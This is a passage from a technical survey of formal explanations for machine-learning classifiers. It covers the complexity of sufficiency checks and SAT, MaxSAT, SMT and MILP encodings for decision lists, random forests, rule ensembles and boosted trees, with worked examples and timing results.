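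Barceló and colleagues tested their methods for k = 1 on a 2020 laptop, using random data and images of handwritten digits. They computed minimal abductive explanations under ℓ₁ distance with the algorithm above and a fast library for finding neighbours. They also searched for the closest binary input with a different class, a problem that is NP-complete under Hamming distance even for k = 1. In one example, changing 13 of an image's 784 pixels changed its classification from 4 to 9.

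For this second task, they compared an integer quadratic program with a SAT encoding. The encoding has one variable for each feature of the new input and one for each training point of the other class. A training point's variable is true if that point is the nearest. For each pair of training points from different classes, a constraint ensures that the new input is closer to the chosen point than to the point of the original class. With 500 points per class, this makes 250,000 constraints. Binary search then finds the smallest possible number of changed features.

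Integer programming scaled significantly better than SAT, although its solver used eight threads and the SAT solver only one. Problems with hundreds of features and thousands of training points took less than two minutes. The experiments did not include the sufficiency check for k ≥ 3.

### Additive models

A *generalised additive model* computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results:

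f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + βₘfₘ(xₘ)

With two classes, the slack rule applies to any such model if we know the lowest and highest value of each component fᵢ. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) showed that finding these values can be the hard part. The table shows how hard the sufficiency check is when the components are *splines*, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, and when they are neural networks. A model with neural network components is called a *neural additive model*.

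| Possible values of each feature | Splines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| a short, fixed list | polynomial | polynomial |
| whole numbers in a large range | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| real numbers | polynomial | coNP-complete |

If a feature has only a few values, we can evaluate its component at each of them, so the type of component doesn't matter. For a cubic spline, the extremes over the real numbers lie at the end of a piece or where the slope is zero, so finding them only requires solving quadratic equations. A neural network can be hard to minimise even with a single input, because one number can encode many Boolean values in its binary digits. The network can extract the digits and evaluate a logical formula on them, so finding its minimum can be as hard as SAT.

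If a component is made of ordinary boosted trees, which compare the feature with thresholds, its minimum and maximum can be found in polynomial time. The sum of such trees is constant between neighbouring thresholds, and there are no more thresholds than nodes, so it is enough to evaluate the component once in each interval. Bassan and colleagues also list components made of boosted trees as hard for large ranges and real numbers, but this can't apply to ordinary trees unless P equals NP.

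Even when the check is hard in theory, a neural additive model should be much easier to explain than an ordinary neural network of the same size. A neural-network verifier can find the range of each component separately by solving m problems with one input each. The slack rule then computes the explanation from these ranges without further calls to the verifier. If the verifier returns a range that is slightly too wide, the explanation still guarantees the class but may contain unnecessary features.

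For ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles, the check is coNP-complete for all three kinds of feature in the table. Sorting a feature's values into a few bins before training therefore makes additive models easier to explain, but not neural networks or tree ensembles.

Many additive models also include terms that depend on two features, which Bassan and colleagues leave to future work. Such terms can make the check hard even when the features are Boolean. For example, the maximum cut problem can be encoded in a score made only of these terms.

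### Constraints between features

To exclude impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man, we can add a condition C(x) that holds only for possible ones. A set of features X is then sufficient if

(∀x ∈ 𝔽) [ C(x) and (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c ]

Cooper and Marques-Silva point out that explaining a classifier under constraints is equivalent to explaining a modified classifier without them. The modified classifier gives every impossible input the same label, positive or negative, as the decision being explained. The check remains easy if this classifier still belongs to an easy family.

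Constraints can make even a trivial classifier hard to explain. Suppose the classifier outputs x₁, and inputs with x₁ = 1 are possible only if the other features satisfy some SAT formula. Then fixing no features guarantees a negative decision exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For a submodular score, approvals remain easy to explain if the constraints are closed under both componentwise minimum and maximum. With a solver, we add the constraints C to the hard constraints and leave the deletion loop unchanged.

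**Constraints can add explanations.** Every abductive explanation found without constraints contains one that is valid with them, but constraints can also create new explanations that have little to do with how the classifier works. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* describes a classifier that uses only one feature, and a constraint that makes this feature 1 exactly when at least about half of the others are 1. With ten other features and a minimum of five, an input of all 1s has 253 explanations. One contains the feature that the classifier uses, and the other 252 are the possible sets of five other features.

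The paper proposes ruling out an explanation if another one applies to all the same inputs and some additional ones. In the example, this leaves only the feature that the classifier uses. Testing whether an explanation meets this condition is complete for Π₂ᴾ, the class of problems of deciding whether, for every first choice, there is a second choice that makes some condition hold. The test is therefore probably harder than the ordinary sufficiency check.

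If the guarantee only has to cover a dataset with r rows and m features, finding such an explanation takes O(r²m²) time. But explanations of different decisions can then contradict each other on inputs outside the dataset. For example, if a dataset contains mice and eagles but no platypuses, "it feeds its young milk" could explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "it lays eggs" could explain why an eagle is not. These explanations contradict each other for a platypus, which does both.

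**Learning constraints from data.** Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract the constraints from the training data. Their program treats each feature in turn as the class and uses a MaxSAT solver to find short if-then rules that predict that feature without errors on the data.

In one example, a classifier predicts a high income for a married high-school graduate who works in sales and whose relationship status is "husband". Without constraints, the only abductive explanation consists of education, marital status, occupation and relationship. The program learns the rule that every husband is married, so the explanation no longer needs marital status. The rule also removes a misleading contrastive explanation that changed only marital status, which would require an unmarried husband.

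A rule that holds throughout the training data may have exceptions elsewhere, and the explanation's guarantee does not cover those exceptions. Yu and colleagues therefore also report which rules each explanation depends on, so that a person can check the rules.

Another way to deal with unlikely inputs is to require only that the class stays the same with probability at least δ. For a decision tree with independent features, this probability is easy to compute by adding up the probabilities of the leaves. Finding a minimal explanation is still NP-hard, according to earlier work cited in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026).

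This is because the deletion loop needs monotonicity, which fails here. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 1, and 0 otherwise, and the instance is (1,1). If each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the class stays the same with 75% probability when we fix neither feature, but only 50% when we fix x₁ at 1.

### Costs by family

The table covers the strict guarantee when there are no constraints between features. "Hard" means the check is coNP-complete. *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2022) gives the polynomial result for d-DNNF circuits.

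| Family | Cost of one sufficiency check | Algorithm or solver |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | linear | search from the root, or Horn clauses |
| Decision graphs in which an input can follow every path | linear | search from the root |
| d-DNNF circuits, including SDDs | polynomial | fix the held features, then count |
| Monotonic classifiers | at most two runs of the classifier | lowest and highest completions |
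| Linear and naive Bayes classifiers | linear | slack rule |
| Additive models with splines, or with few values per feature | polynomial | range of each component, then slack rule |
| Neural additive models with real-valued features | hard | verifier for each component, then slack rule |
| Submodular scores over finite domains | polynomial for positive decisions, hard in general for negative ones | submodular minimisation, or a solver |
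| DNFs and decision sets | linear for the default class, hard for the other | pass through the terms, or SAT |
| Decision lists | hard | SAT |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | polynomial | linear programs (Euclidean), or one test per training point (ℓ₁ and Hamming) |
| Nearest neighbours, fixed k ≥ 3, Euclidean | polynomial, but the exponent grows with k | linear programs |
| Nearest neighbours, fixed k ≥ 3, ℓ₁ or Hamming | hard | MILP or SAT |
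| Random forests | hard | SAT |
| Boosted trees | hard | SMT, MILP or MaxSAT |
| Neural networks | hard | MILP, SMT or a neural-network verifier |

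## Rule lists and random forests as SAT problems

The sufficiency check is hard for both decision lists and random forests, so researchers use a SAT solver for it. The encoding takes only a few clauses for a decision list but many more for a random forest, where it must also represent the vote count.

### Decision lists

Suppose a lender uses this decision list, in which the first matching rule determines the class:

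1. If the applicant has defaulted before (x₁ = 1), refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant owns property (x₂ = 1) and has a guarantor (x₃ = 1), approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant is unemployed (x₄ = 1), refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

The applicant (0,0,1,0) has a job and a guarantor, owns no property and has never defaulted. None of the first three rules applies, so the lender approves by default. Beyond that, the list contains no reason for the approval.

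A refusal requires rule 1 or rule 3 to decide the case. We introduce one variable for each, f₁ and f₃, and describe when they can be true:

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬f₁ ∨ x₁ | rule 1 decides only if there was an earlier default |
| ¬f₃ ∨ x₄ | rule 3 decides only if the applicant is unemployed |
| ¬f₃ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ | rule 3 decides only if rule 2 doesn't apply |
| f₁ ∨ f₃ | at least one of the two rules decides |

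Rule 3 also requires that rule 1 doesn't apply, but we can leave that clause out because the lender refuses anyway if rule 1 applies. Only earlier rules with the *predicted* class can prevent a change of class.

If we hold x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 0, the first two clauses make f₁ and f₃ false, which contradicts the last clause. Features 1 and 4 are therefore sufficient. If we free feature 1, the solver finds the refused applicant (1,0,1,0), and if we free feature 4, it finds (0,0,1,1). The abductive explanation is {1,4}: the applicant has never defaulted and has a job, and the guarantor is irrelevant.

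In a longer list, each refusing rule needs a clause for every earlier approving rule, so the number of clauses can grow with the square of the number of rules. Extra variables that mean "no approving rule has applied so far" avoid this growth, because each variable depends only on the previous one and on a single rule. The problem is hard because of rules with several conditions. To keep such a rule from applying, the solver must choose which condition fails, and the choices for different rules can conflict.

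### Turning a forest into clauses

Izza and Marques-Silva translate a random forest in four steps.

**Intervals.** A tree compares a numerical feature with thresholds, so the forest treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) gives a small forest that classifies irises and compares petal width with 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65. These thresholds make four intervals, and each gets a Boolean variable. A categorical feature gets one variable per value, and a binary feature needs only one.

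Other constraints connect the intervals to the tests in the trees. The test "width > 0.75" holds in the last three intervals, but listing all the intervals for each test makes the constraints long when a feature has many thresholds. A shorter constraint makes the test true exactly when the width is in the second interval or above 1.55.

Because of the intervals, an explanation covers a range of values. For example, an explanation that contains a petal width of 0.2 also holds for every other width up to 0.75.

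**Paths.** Each path becomes an implication. If all its conditions hold, the tree votes for the class at the leaf.

Each tree has one vote variable per class, and a constraint makes exactly one of them true. Without this constraint, the solver could set extra vote variables to true, giving a tree more than one vote.

**The winner.** Suppose there are M trees, and the forest predicted class j. As in the circuits of Ji and Darwiche, the encoding compares classes by counting two true/false values per tree. Class k gets more votes than j exactly when

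(votes for k) + (trees that don't vote for j) ≥ M + 1

Izza and Marques-Silva break ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed order. If k comes before j, a tie is enough for k to beat j, so the right-hand side is M. A condition that at least a certain number of variables are true is called a *cardinality constraint*, and Izza and Marques-Silva translate it into clauses with a circuit similar to a sorting network.

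With only two classes, it is enough to count the votes for the other class, which needs more than half, or exactly half if it wins ties. For a class that wins ties, the threshold should be n/2 rounded up. Izza and colleagues print it as n/2 rounded down, which is correct for their forests of 100 trees but would let a class win with one vote in a forest of three.

### Two comparisons for any number of classes

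With 26 classes, a counterexample can belong to any of the 25 that the forest didn't predict. The obvious encoding has one cardinality constraint for each of those 25 classes, each over 200 values if there are 100 trees. Izza and Marques-Silva's encoding needs only two cardinality constraints in total.

The solver chooses a challenger, and the encoding then compares only that class with the predicted class j. The encoding uses two comparisons because classes before j in the order need a total of M and classes after it need M + 1.

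Each comparison contains M placeholder variables z₁, …, z_M where the challenger's votes would be. A selector variable p_k is true if class k is the challenger. For each tree i, the constraint

p_k → (zᵢ ↔ tree i votes for k)

copies the votes for k into the placeholders. This takes two short clauses per tree and class, which is much cheaper than another cardinality constraint.

Both comparisons must succeed, but a counterexample needs only one class that beats j. Each comparison therefore also includes a dummy class that gets a vote from every tree. The solver may choose the dummy in one comparison but not in both, so at least one real class must beat j.

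For example, suppose there are five classes and the forest predicted class 3. In the first comparison, the solver can choose class 1, class 2 or a dummy, and in the second it can choose class 4, class 5 or a dummy. To find an input on which class 5 beats class 3, the solver chooses the dummy in the first comparison and class 5 in the second. Another class might get even more votes than class 5, but class 3 loses either way.

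### A forest with three trees

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the encoding with a forest that predicts heart disease from blocked arteries (feature 1), good blood circulation (2), chest pain (3) and weight (4).

| Tree | Votes "yes" if the patient has |
|---|---|
| 1 | blocked arteries and chest pain |
| 2 | poor circulation and a weight above 75 |
| 3 | good circulation and blocked arteries, or poor circulation and chest pain |

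The patient, written as (1,0,1,70), has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote "yes" and tree 2 votes "no", so the prediction is "yes". The hard constraints describe the three trees and require at least two "no" votes. The soft constraints fix the patient's four values, with the weight represented by the interval up to 75.

| Feature tried | Features still held | Counterexample | Trees that vote "no" | Action |
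|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | (0,0,1,70) | 1 and 2 | keep 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | none | | drop 2 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | (1,0,0,70) | all three | keep 3 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | none | | drop 4 |

The explanation is {1,3} (blocked arteries and chest pain). In the last check, the two fixed values immediately determine the vote of tree 1. Tree 3 first tests circulation, which is free, so the solver has to try both of its values to show that the tree votes "yes" either way. In a forest of 100 trees, such cases can multiply, so a check may take exponential time.

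### The 2021 experiment

Izza and Marques-Silva tested the encoding on 32 public datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 26 classes. Each forest had 100 trees with a depth of 3 to 8. They had tried 30 to 200 trees, and 100 gave the best accuracy. On a dual-core laptop, the mean time per explanation was below one second for all but three datasets. The table compares some of the results with those of the sampling-based explainer Anchor.

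| Dataset | Features | Classes | Nodes in the forest | Mean time, SAT | Mean time, Anchor | Instances on which SAT was faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banknote | 4 | 2 | 2,772 | 0.02 s | 0.19 s | 100% |
| magic | 10 | 2 | 9,840 | 0.14 s | 0.91 s | 99% |
| ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 2,096 | 0.03 s | 12.43 s | 100% |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 12,004 | 0.94 s | 3.68 s | 96% |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 10,176 | 1.15 s | 1.67 s | 66% |
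| letter | 16 | 26 | 44,304 | 1.61 s | 2.48 s | 70% |
| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 6,198 | 2.78 s | 28.15 s | 100% |

Explanations were slow to compute for three datasets, vowel, letter and karhunen, all of which have at least ten classes. The number of nodes matters less. The forest for magic has more nodes than the one for karhunen, but its explanations took a twentieth of the time.

The SAT method was faster than Anchor on 8,438 of the 8,746 instances, and Anchor's mean time was 14.22 times longer. However, the two programs solve different problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that Anchor's results are only heuristic approximations, and Izza and Marques-Silva didn't compare the accuracy of the explanations. Anchor also works with any classifier, without access to the trees. The comparison shows that an exact answer can be computed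 in a practical amount of time for forests of this size, but not which program gives more useful explanations.

Correct explanations can still be too long to be useful. Izza and colleagues report that explanations for the karhunen dataset contain 35 of the 64 features on average, and those for the sonar dataset contain 36 of 60. Contrastive explanations are much shorter, averaging 10.6 and 7 features respectively. Computing them took less than a second on average for each of the 31 datasets in the 2026 paper.

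Tree depth is the main limit on the encoding because there is one implication per path, and each additional level can double the number of paths. Izza and colleagues recommend the encoding for depths up to 6 and consider it intractable from a depth of about 8 to 10. The limit isn't sharp, since the 2021 forest for the letter dataset had a depth of 8. But scikit-learn, which was used to train these forests, doesn't limit depth by default, so other forests trained with it can be much deeper than any in the experiment.

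### Fairness and relevance

A SAT solver can use the same clauses to check properties of a whole forest. A classifier is *individually fair* if two people who differ only in protected features, such as race or gender, always get the same class. This means that the protected features are never a weak contrastive explanation of a decision.

To check this, Izza and colleagues encode the forest twice, once for each person. They require the two people to have the same unprotected features but different predicted classes, so a solution is a pair whom the forest treats unequally. The solver found such pairs for the forests trained on the Adult, COMPAS and Ricci datasets, and proved that none exists for the forest trained on German Credit. Each answer took less than half a second, including the encoding.

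It is harder to decide whether a feature appears in at least one explanation of a particular decision. One direct method is to write the question as a quantified Boolean formula, which can contain both "for all" and "there exists". Marques-Silva describes a method that instead calls a SAT solver repeatedly on a simplified version of the problem, refining that version after each wrong answer. For random forests, this was orders of magnitude faster than the direct method.

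### Majoritary reasons

In 2022, Gilles Audemard and colleagues proposed an explanation that is easier to compute for forests with two classes and binary features. A *majoritary reason* is a minimal set of features held fixed for which more than half of the trees, each considered separately, are certain to vote for the predicted class. Searching each tree checks this condition in linear time, so the deletion loop finds a majoritary reason in polynomial time without a solver.

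A majoritary reason guarantees the forest's decision, just as an abductive explanation does, but it may contain features that the forest doesn't need. Suppose one tree votes "yes" if x₂ = 1, another votes "yes" if x₂ = 0, and a third votes "yes" if x₁ = 1. The first two always cancel out, so the forest's decision depends only on x₁. For the input (1,1), the abductive explanation is {1}. But holding feature 1 fixed settles only the third tree's vote, so the majoritary reason is {1,2}.

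In the heart-disease forest, the two kinds of explanation coincide. Blocked arteries and chest pain guarantee the votes of trees 1 and 3 separately.

Every majoritary reason contains an abductive explanation, so the deletion loop can start from a majoritary reason and use a SAT solver only to remove the features that are still redundant. Finding a *smallest* majoritary reason is harder, and Audemard and colleagues used MaxSAT to do it.

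### Forests that average probabilities

The SAT encoding assumes that each tree casts one vote. In scikit-learn, a leaf instead stores a probability for each class, and the forest averages these probabilities over all the trees. The two methods can give different predictions. If three trees give "yes" probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, a majority vote gives "no", but the average is 0.57, so scikit-learn predicts "yes".

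A vote variable records only which class a tree prefers, so the cardinality constraints cannot represent the average probability. The encoding needs a variable for each leaf, multiplied by the probability stored there. An inequality over a weighted sum of Boolean variables is a *pseudo-Boolean constraint*. It can take many clauses to express because a sum of 100 arbitrary decimals can have exponentially many possible values, compared with only 101 for a vote count over 100 trees.

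Izza and Marques-Silva avoided the problem by modifying scikit-learn so that its forests used majority votes. Their explanations therefore aren't guaranteed to hold for an ordinary scikit-learn forest with the same trees. Izza and colleagues now handle averaged probabilities with MaxSAT, using a method first developed for boosted trees.

### Rule ensembles

Another way to deal with weighted sums is to choose a model with fewer parts and round its weights. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) do this for rule ensembles, which are models made of weighted rules, in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*. Unlike a decision list, which uses only the first matching rule, a rule ensemble adds the weight of every matching rule to the score of a class and predicts the class with the highest score. The program Boomer learns the rules one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier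 ones.

The following small ensemble classifies irises. The weights are rounded to one decimal place, and the table combines rules with the same conditions.

| Condition | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| petal length ≤ 2.45 | +0.4 | −0.2 | |
| petal length > 2.45 | −0.2 | | |
| petal length > 5.05 and sepal width > 2.75 | | −0.2 | |
| petal width > 1.75 | | | +0.7 |

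A flower with a petal length of 1.4, a petal width of 0.2 and a sepal width of 3.5 scores 0.1 for setosa, −0.5 for versicolor and −0.4 for virginica, so the prediction is setosa.

The encoding has one variable for each distinct set of conditions. It is simpler than for trees, because no constraint has to select exactly one leaf per tree. Let a, b and d stand for the conditions "petal length ≤ 2.45", "petal length > 2.45" and "petal width > 1.75". Virginica scores at least as high as setosa if

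−0.4 + 0.7d ≥ −0.3 + 0.4a − 0.2b

Pseudo-Boolean constraints need whole numbers, so we multiply by 10 and rearrange:

7d + 2b − 4a ≥ 1

If we fix only the petal length, a is 1 and b is 0. The constraint then holds if d = 1, so a flower with this petal length and a petal width of 2 is classified as virginica. If we fix only the petal width, a longer petal can make the flower versicolor. The abductive explanation therefore contains both petal length and petal width. Hu and colleagues mistakenly state that petal length alone is enough. Even with the original weights, a wide petal gives virginica 0.28 and setosa 0.07.

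They compared these rule ensembles with boosted trees from XGBoost, which also add up weights. On 21 tabular datasets, the rule ensembles averaged 130 rules, while the boosted trees averaged 401 distinct paths. Test accuracy was almost the same, at 93.1% for the rules and 93.3% for the trees. The existing MaxSAT method took an average of 0.72 seconds per explanation for the trees and 0.09 seconds for the rules. The new SAT encoding took 0.02 seconds with weights rounded to two decimal places and 0.01 seconds with one. Rounding to one decimal place reduced the accuracy of the rules to 92.3%.

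The differences were much larger on MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels and the deletion loop has to test every one. The table shows one model of each type, with 100 images to explain and a two-hour limit per image.

| Model | Weights | Solver | Test accuracy | Mean time | Images explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | original | MaxSAT | 95.7% | 3,025 s | 100 |
| Boosted trees | two decimals | SAT | 95.7% | 2,278 s | 68 |
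| Boosted trees | one decimal | SAT | 95.7% | 39 s | 100 |
| Rule ensemble | original | MaxSAT | 95.6% | 4,262 s | 100 |
| Rule ensemble | two decimals | SAT | 95.6% | 568 s | 100 |
| Rule ensemble | one decimal | SAT | 93.3% | 26 s | 100 |

Most of the improvement in explanation time comes from rounding the weights, although Hu and colleagues emphasise the advantage of rules. With the original weights, the rule ensemble took longer to explain than the trees. After rounding to one decimal place, the trees took only slightly longer than the rules and lost no accuracy. Running times were more predictable for rules. Across all the models rounded to one decimal place, the slowest explanation took 95 seconds for rules and 4,768 seconds for trees.

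A guarantee for a rounded model doesn't extend to the original, so a bank that relies on these explanations would have to make its decisions with the rounded model. Each extra decimal place makes the pseudo-Boolean constraints larger. For the rule ensemble in the table, adding a second decimal place increased the encoding from about 262,000 clauses to just over a million.

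## Boosted trees: from SMT and MILP to MaxSAT

Boosted trees also combine many decision trees into one classifier. A program such as XGBoost trains the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each leaf holds a number, its *weight*, instead of a vote. With several classes, each tree belongs to one class, and a class's score is the sum of the weights that the input reaches in that class's trees. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

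With two classes, the model needs only one score, whose sign determines the prediction. Yu and colleagues give an example with three trees that predict whether somebody has a high income. For a married salesman, the trees give the weights 0.1063, 0.0707 and −0.0128, which add up to 0.1642, so the model predicts a high income. If he had a service job instead, the second weight would be −0.2231 and the sum would be −0.1296, which would change the prediction.

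One large weight can outweigh several small ones, so counting trees isn't enough here. A majority vote is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1, so the sufficiency check is at least as hard for boosted trees as for random forests.

### An example with two trees

Suppose a lender's model has one tree for each class:

```
Score for "approve":
steady income:
    under 40:      0.3   (leaf a1)
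    40 or over:    0.6   (leaf a2)
no steady income: -0.4   (leaf a3)

Score for "refuse":
under 40:         -0.2   (leaf b1)
40 or over:
    guarantor:    -0.1   (leaf b2)
    no guarantor:  0.4   (leaf b3)
```

The features are income (1), age group (2) and guarantor (3). An applicant under 40 with a steady income and a guarantor scores 0.3 for "approve" and −0.2 for "refuse", so the lender approves.

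To check whether the income alone guarantees approval, we hold it fixed and look for the largest possible value of the "refuse" score minus the "approve" score:

| Free features | Refuse | Approve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 40, with or without a guarantor | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 40 or over, with a guarantor | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| 40 or over, without a guarantor | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

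The maximum is −0.2, so the score for "refuse" always stays below the score for the predicted class, and {1} is sufficient. If we let the income vary and fix the other two features, the difference can reach −0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.2. The income is therefore necessary, and {1} is the only abductive explanation.

With more than two classes, we need one maximum for each rival class, and all of them must be negative. A passage in the 2026 paper by Izza and colleagues says that one negative maximum is enough, but that would rule out only one rival. Their example model has two trees for each of three iris species. If we hold a flower's petal length at 1.4, setosa always scores 0.723, versicolor at most 0.641 and virginica always −0.416. The maximum values of each rival's score minus setosa's are −0.082 and −1.139, so the petal length alone guarantees that the model predicts setosa.

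### The SMT and MILP encodings

A real model has too many combinations of leaves to list, so we need a solver. The SMT encoding has a Boolean variable for each test in the trees and a real-valued variable for each tree's contribution. Each path becomes an implication. If s₁ and s₂ are the contributions of the lender's two trees, the first path gives

(steady income ∧ under 40) → s₁ = 0.3

The last constraint, s₂ ≥ s₁, requires "refuse" to score at least as high as "approve". If the solver finds no solution with the income held fixed, the income is sufficient.

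The weakness of this encoding is the final inequality, which sums a weight from every tree. In a model with hundreds of trees, fixing the outcomes of a few tests rarely determines whether the inequality holds, so the solver may have to try many combinations before it can rule out a counterexample.

In a MILP encoding, each leaf has a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise. Exactly one leaf per tree has the value 1, and linear inequalities connect the leaves to the tests on their paths. The solver then maximises the difference directly:

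−0.2b₁ − 0.1b₂ + 0.4b₃ − 0.3a₁ − 0.6a₂ + 0.4a₃

Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, found the commercial MILP solver CPLEX much slower than the SMT solver Z3. However, they ran CPLEX on the encoding designed for SMT, so a formulation written for MILP might have been faster. Izza and colleagues argue that SMT usually beats MILP on tree ensembles because the trees produce so many Boolean variables, and that MILP suits neural networks better.

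### Moving the weights into the objective

Ignatiev and colleagues removed the arithmetic from the constraints. Their hard clauses specify only which intervals the feature values lie in, which leaf each combination of tests leads to, and that an input reaches exactly one leaf per tree. The weights appear only on the soft clauses, and a MaxSAT solver maximises the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses.

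Soft clauses need positive weights. A leaf that lowers the difference by 0.3 therefore becomes a reward of 0.3 for *not* reaching it, and we subtract 0.3 from the total afterwards. For the lender, the soft clauses are:

| Soft clause | ¬b₁ | ¬b₂ | b₃ | ¬a₁ | ¬a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

These weights add up to 2.0, and the constant to subtract is 1.2. If all six clauses could hold together, the difference would be 0.8.

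The solver lowers this limit step by step. It looks for an unsatisfiable core, which here is a set of soft clauses that cannot all hold. At least one of them must fail, so the solver lowers the limit by the smallest weight in the core. It then subtracts that amount from each clause in the core and continues with the remaining weights. With the income held fixed, the search might go like this:

| Core | Why its clauses can't all hold | Limit on the difference |
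|---|---|---|
| a₃ | an applicant with an income can't reach a₃ | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| ¬a₁, ¬a₂ | the applicant must reach a₁ or a₂ | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| b₃, ¬a₂ | b₃ requires an age of 40 or over, which leads to a₂ | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 |

The limit is now negative, so no counterexample exists and the solver can stop.

### What made it fast

The check needs only the sign of the maximum difference, so the solver stops as soon as its upper bound on the maximum falls below zero or it finds an input for which the difference is zero or more. In a large model, either can happen long before the solver finds the maximum.

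**Reusing cores.** The deletion loop solves almost the same problem many times, with different features fixed. All three cores above depend on the income but not on the guarantor, so any that the solver finds while the guarantor is fixed remain valid after the loop frees the guarantor. For each core, the program records the fixed features and earlier cores it depends on. Each core the program can reuse saves a SAT call. In tests by Izza and colleagues, this incremental mode was faster on 98.6% of instances, with an average speed-up of 2.6 times.

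Nearly every leaf has a different weight, and a core that contains a tiny weight barely lowers the limit. The solver therefore groups similar weights and starts with the heaviest group. Standard grouping methods often failed on these models, so Ignatiev and colleagues developed one based on the distances between weights.

XGBoost often repeats the same path in several trees. One variable can represent all the copies, and its weight is the sum of theirs. In the iris model, both setosa trees test only whether the petal length is below 2.45, so their weights of 0.42762 and 0.29522 add up to 0.72284.

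For contrastive explanations, the order in which rival classes are tried also affects the running time, because the check stops once one rival succeeds. Izza and colleagues noticed that most counterexamples belonged to two or three classes, so their program first tries the classes that have recently succeeded. On the waveform-40 dataset, this ordering and the reuse of parts of earlier solutions together cut the average time from 24.4 to 3.5 seconds.

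### Times against SMT

Ignatiev and colleagues compared MaxSAT with SMT on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features and 2 to 11 classes. The models had 50 trees per class, up to 550 in total, with a maximum depth of 3 or 4. On a dual-core laptop, MaxSAT took an average of 3.2 seconds per explanation and at most 42 seconds. SMT took an average of 16.7 seconds and at most almost 25 minutes.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | SMT, mean | SMT, slowest | MaxSAT, mean | MaxSAT, slowest |
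|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 3 | 0.13 s | 2.8 s | 0.11 s | 0.5 s |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 2.0 s | 12.5 s | 0.7 s | 1.0 s |
| biodegradation | 41 | 2 | 14.7 s | 234 s | 2.3 s | 5.3 s |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 29.5 s | 126 s | 4.0 s | 5.6 s |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 42.8 s | 440 s | 10.1 s | 41.9 s |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 60.5 s | 464 s | 11.9 s | 17.6 s |
| texture | 40 | 11 | 150.9 s | 1,482 s | 24.7 s | 40.6 s |

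MaxSAT's advantage is largest on the hardest models, and its running times vary much less. On easy models, SMT is often as good. For ann-thyroid, SMT was faster on 80% of the instances, although a few slow ones raised its average. Encoding size is a poor guide to running time. For texture, the MaxSAT encoding has 82,625 clauses, compared with 4,576 constraints for SMT.

The 2026 experiments by Izza and colleagues covered 31 datasets and added contrastive explanations. SMT was sometimes faster on small two-class datasets, but it often exceeded the 300-second limit on larger ones, where MaxSAT finished.

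They also applied the method to random forests that average probabilities, as scikit-learn's do. They copied each tree once per class and used that class's probabilities as leaf weights. MaxSAT found every abductive explanation within a minute, while SMT timed out on some instances.

All these models are fairly small. Izza and colleagues recommend the method for up to 100 trees per class, with a maximum depth of 6, the same as for random forests. Hu and colleagues warn that both SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale to more and deeper trees.

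### Bounding each tree separately

In *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees* (2023), Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues proposed a test that needs no solver. Over all inputs with the held values, it finds the lowest weight that each tree of the predicted class can give and the highest weight that each tree of a rival class can give. The held features are sufficient if the sum of the lowest weights exceeds the sum of the highest weights for every rival class.

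One pass through a tree finds its lowest or highest reachable weight, so the test takes linear time. The deletion loop can use this test in place of the exact check because fixing more features never loosens the bounds. The result is a minimal set of features that passes the test, which Audemard and colleagues call a *tree-specific explanation*.

The test is sound: if a set passes, it guarantees the class. But it is incomplete, because the extreme leaves of different trees may require contradictory feature values. For the lender, the two checks give different results:

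| Feature tried | Features still held | Exact maximum | Limit from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 0.2: keep 1 | −0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.2: keep 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | −0.5: drop 2 | −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4: drop 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.2: drop 3 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1: keep 3 |

The exact check gives {1}, while the separate bounds give {1,3}, in which the guarantor is redundant. In the last row, the "refuse" tree reaches 0.4 only for applicants aged 40 or over, and the "approve" tree falls to 0.3 only for applicants under 40, so no applicant can produce both values. The MaxSAT solver had also reached a limit of 0.1 after its first two cores, which each involved only one tree. It needed the third core, which involved both trees, to prove that the income was sufficient.

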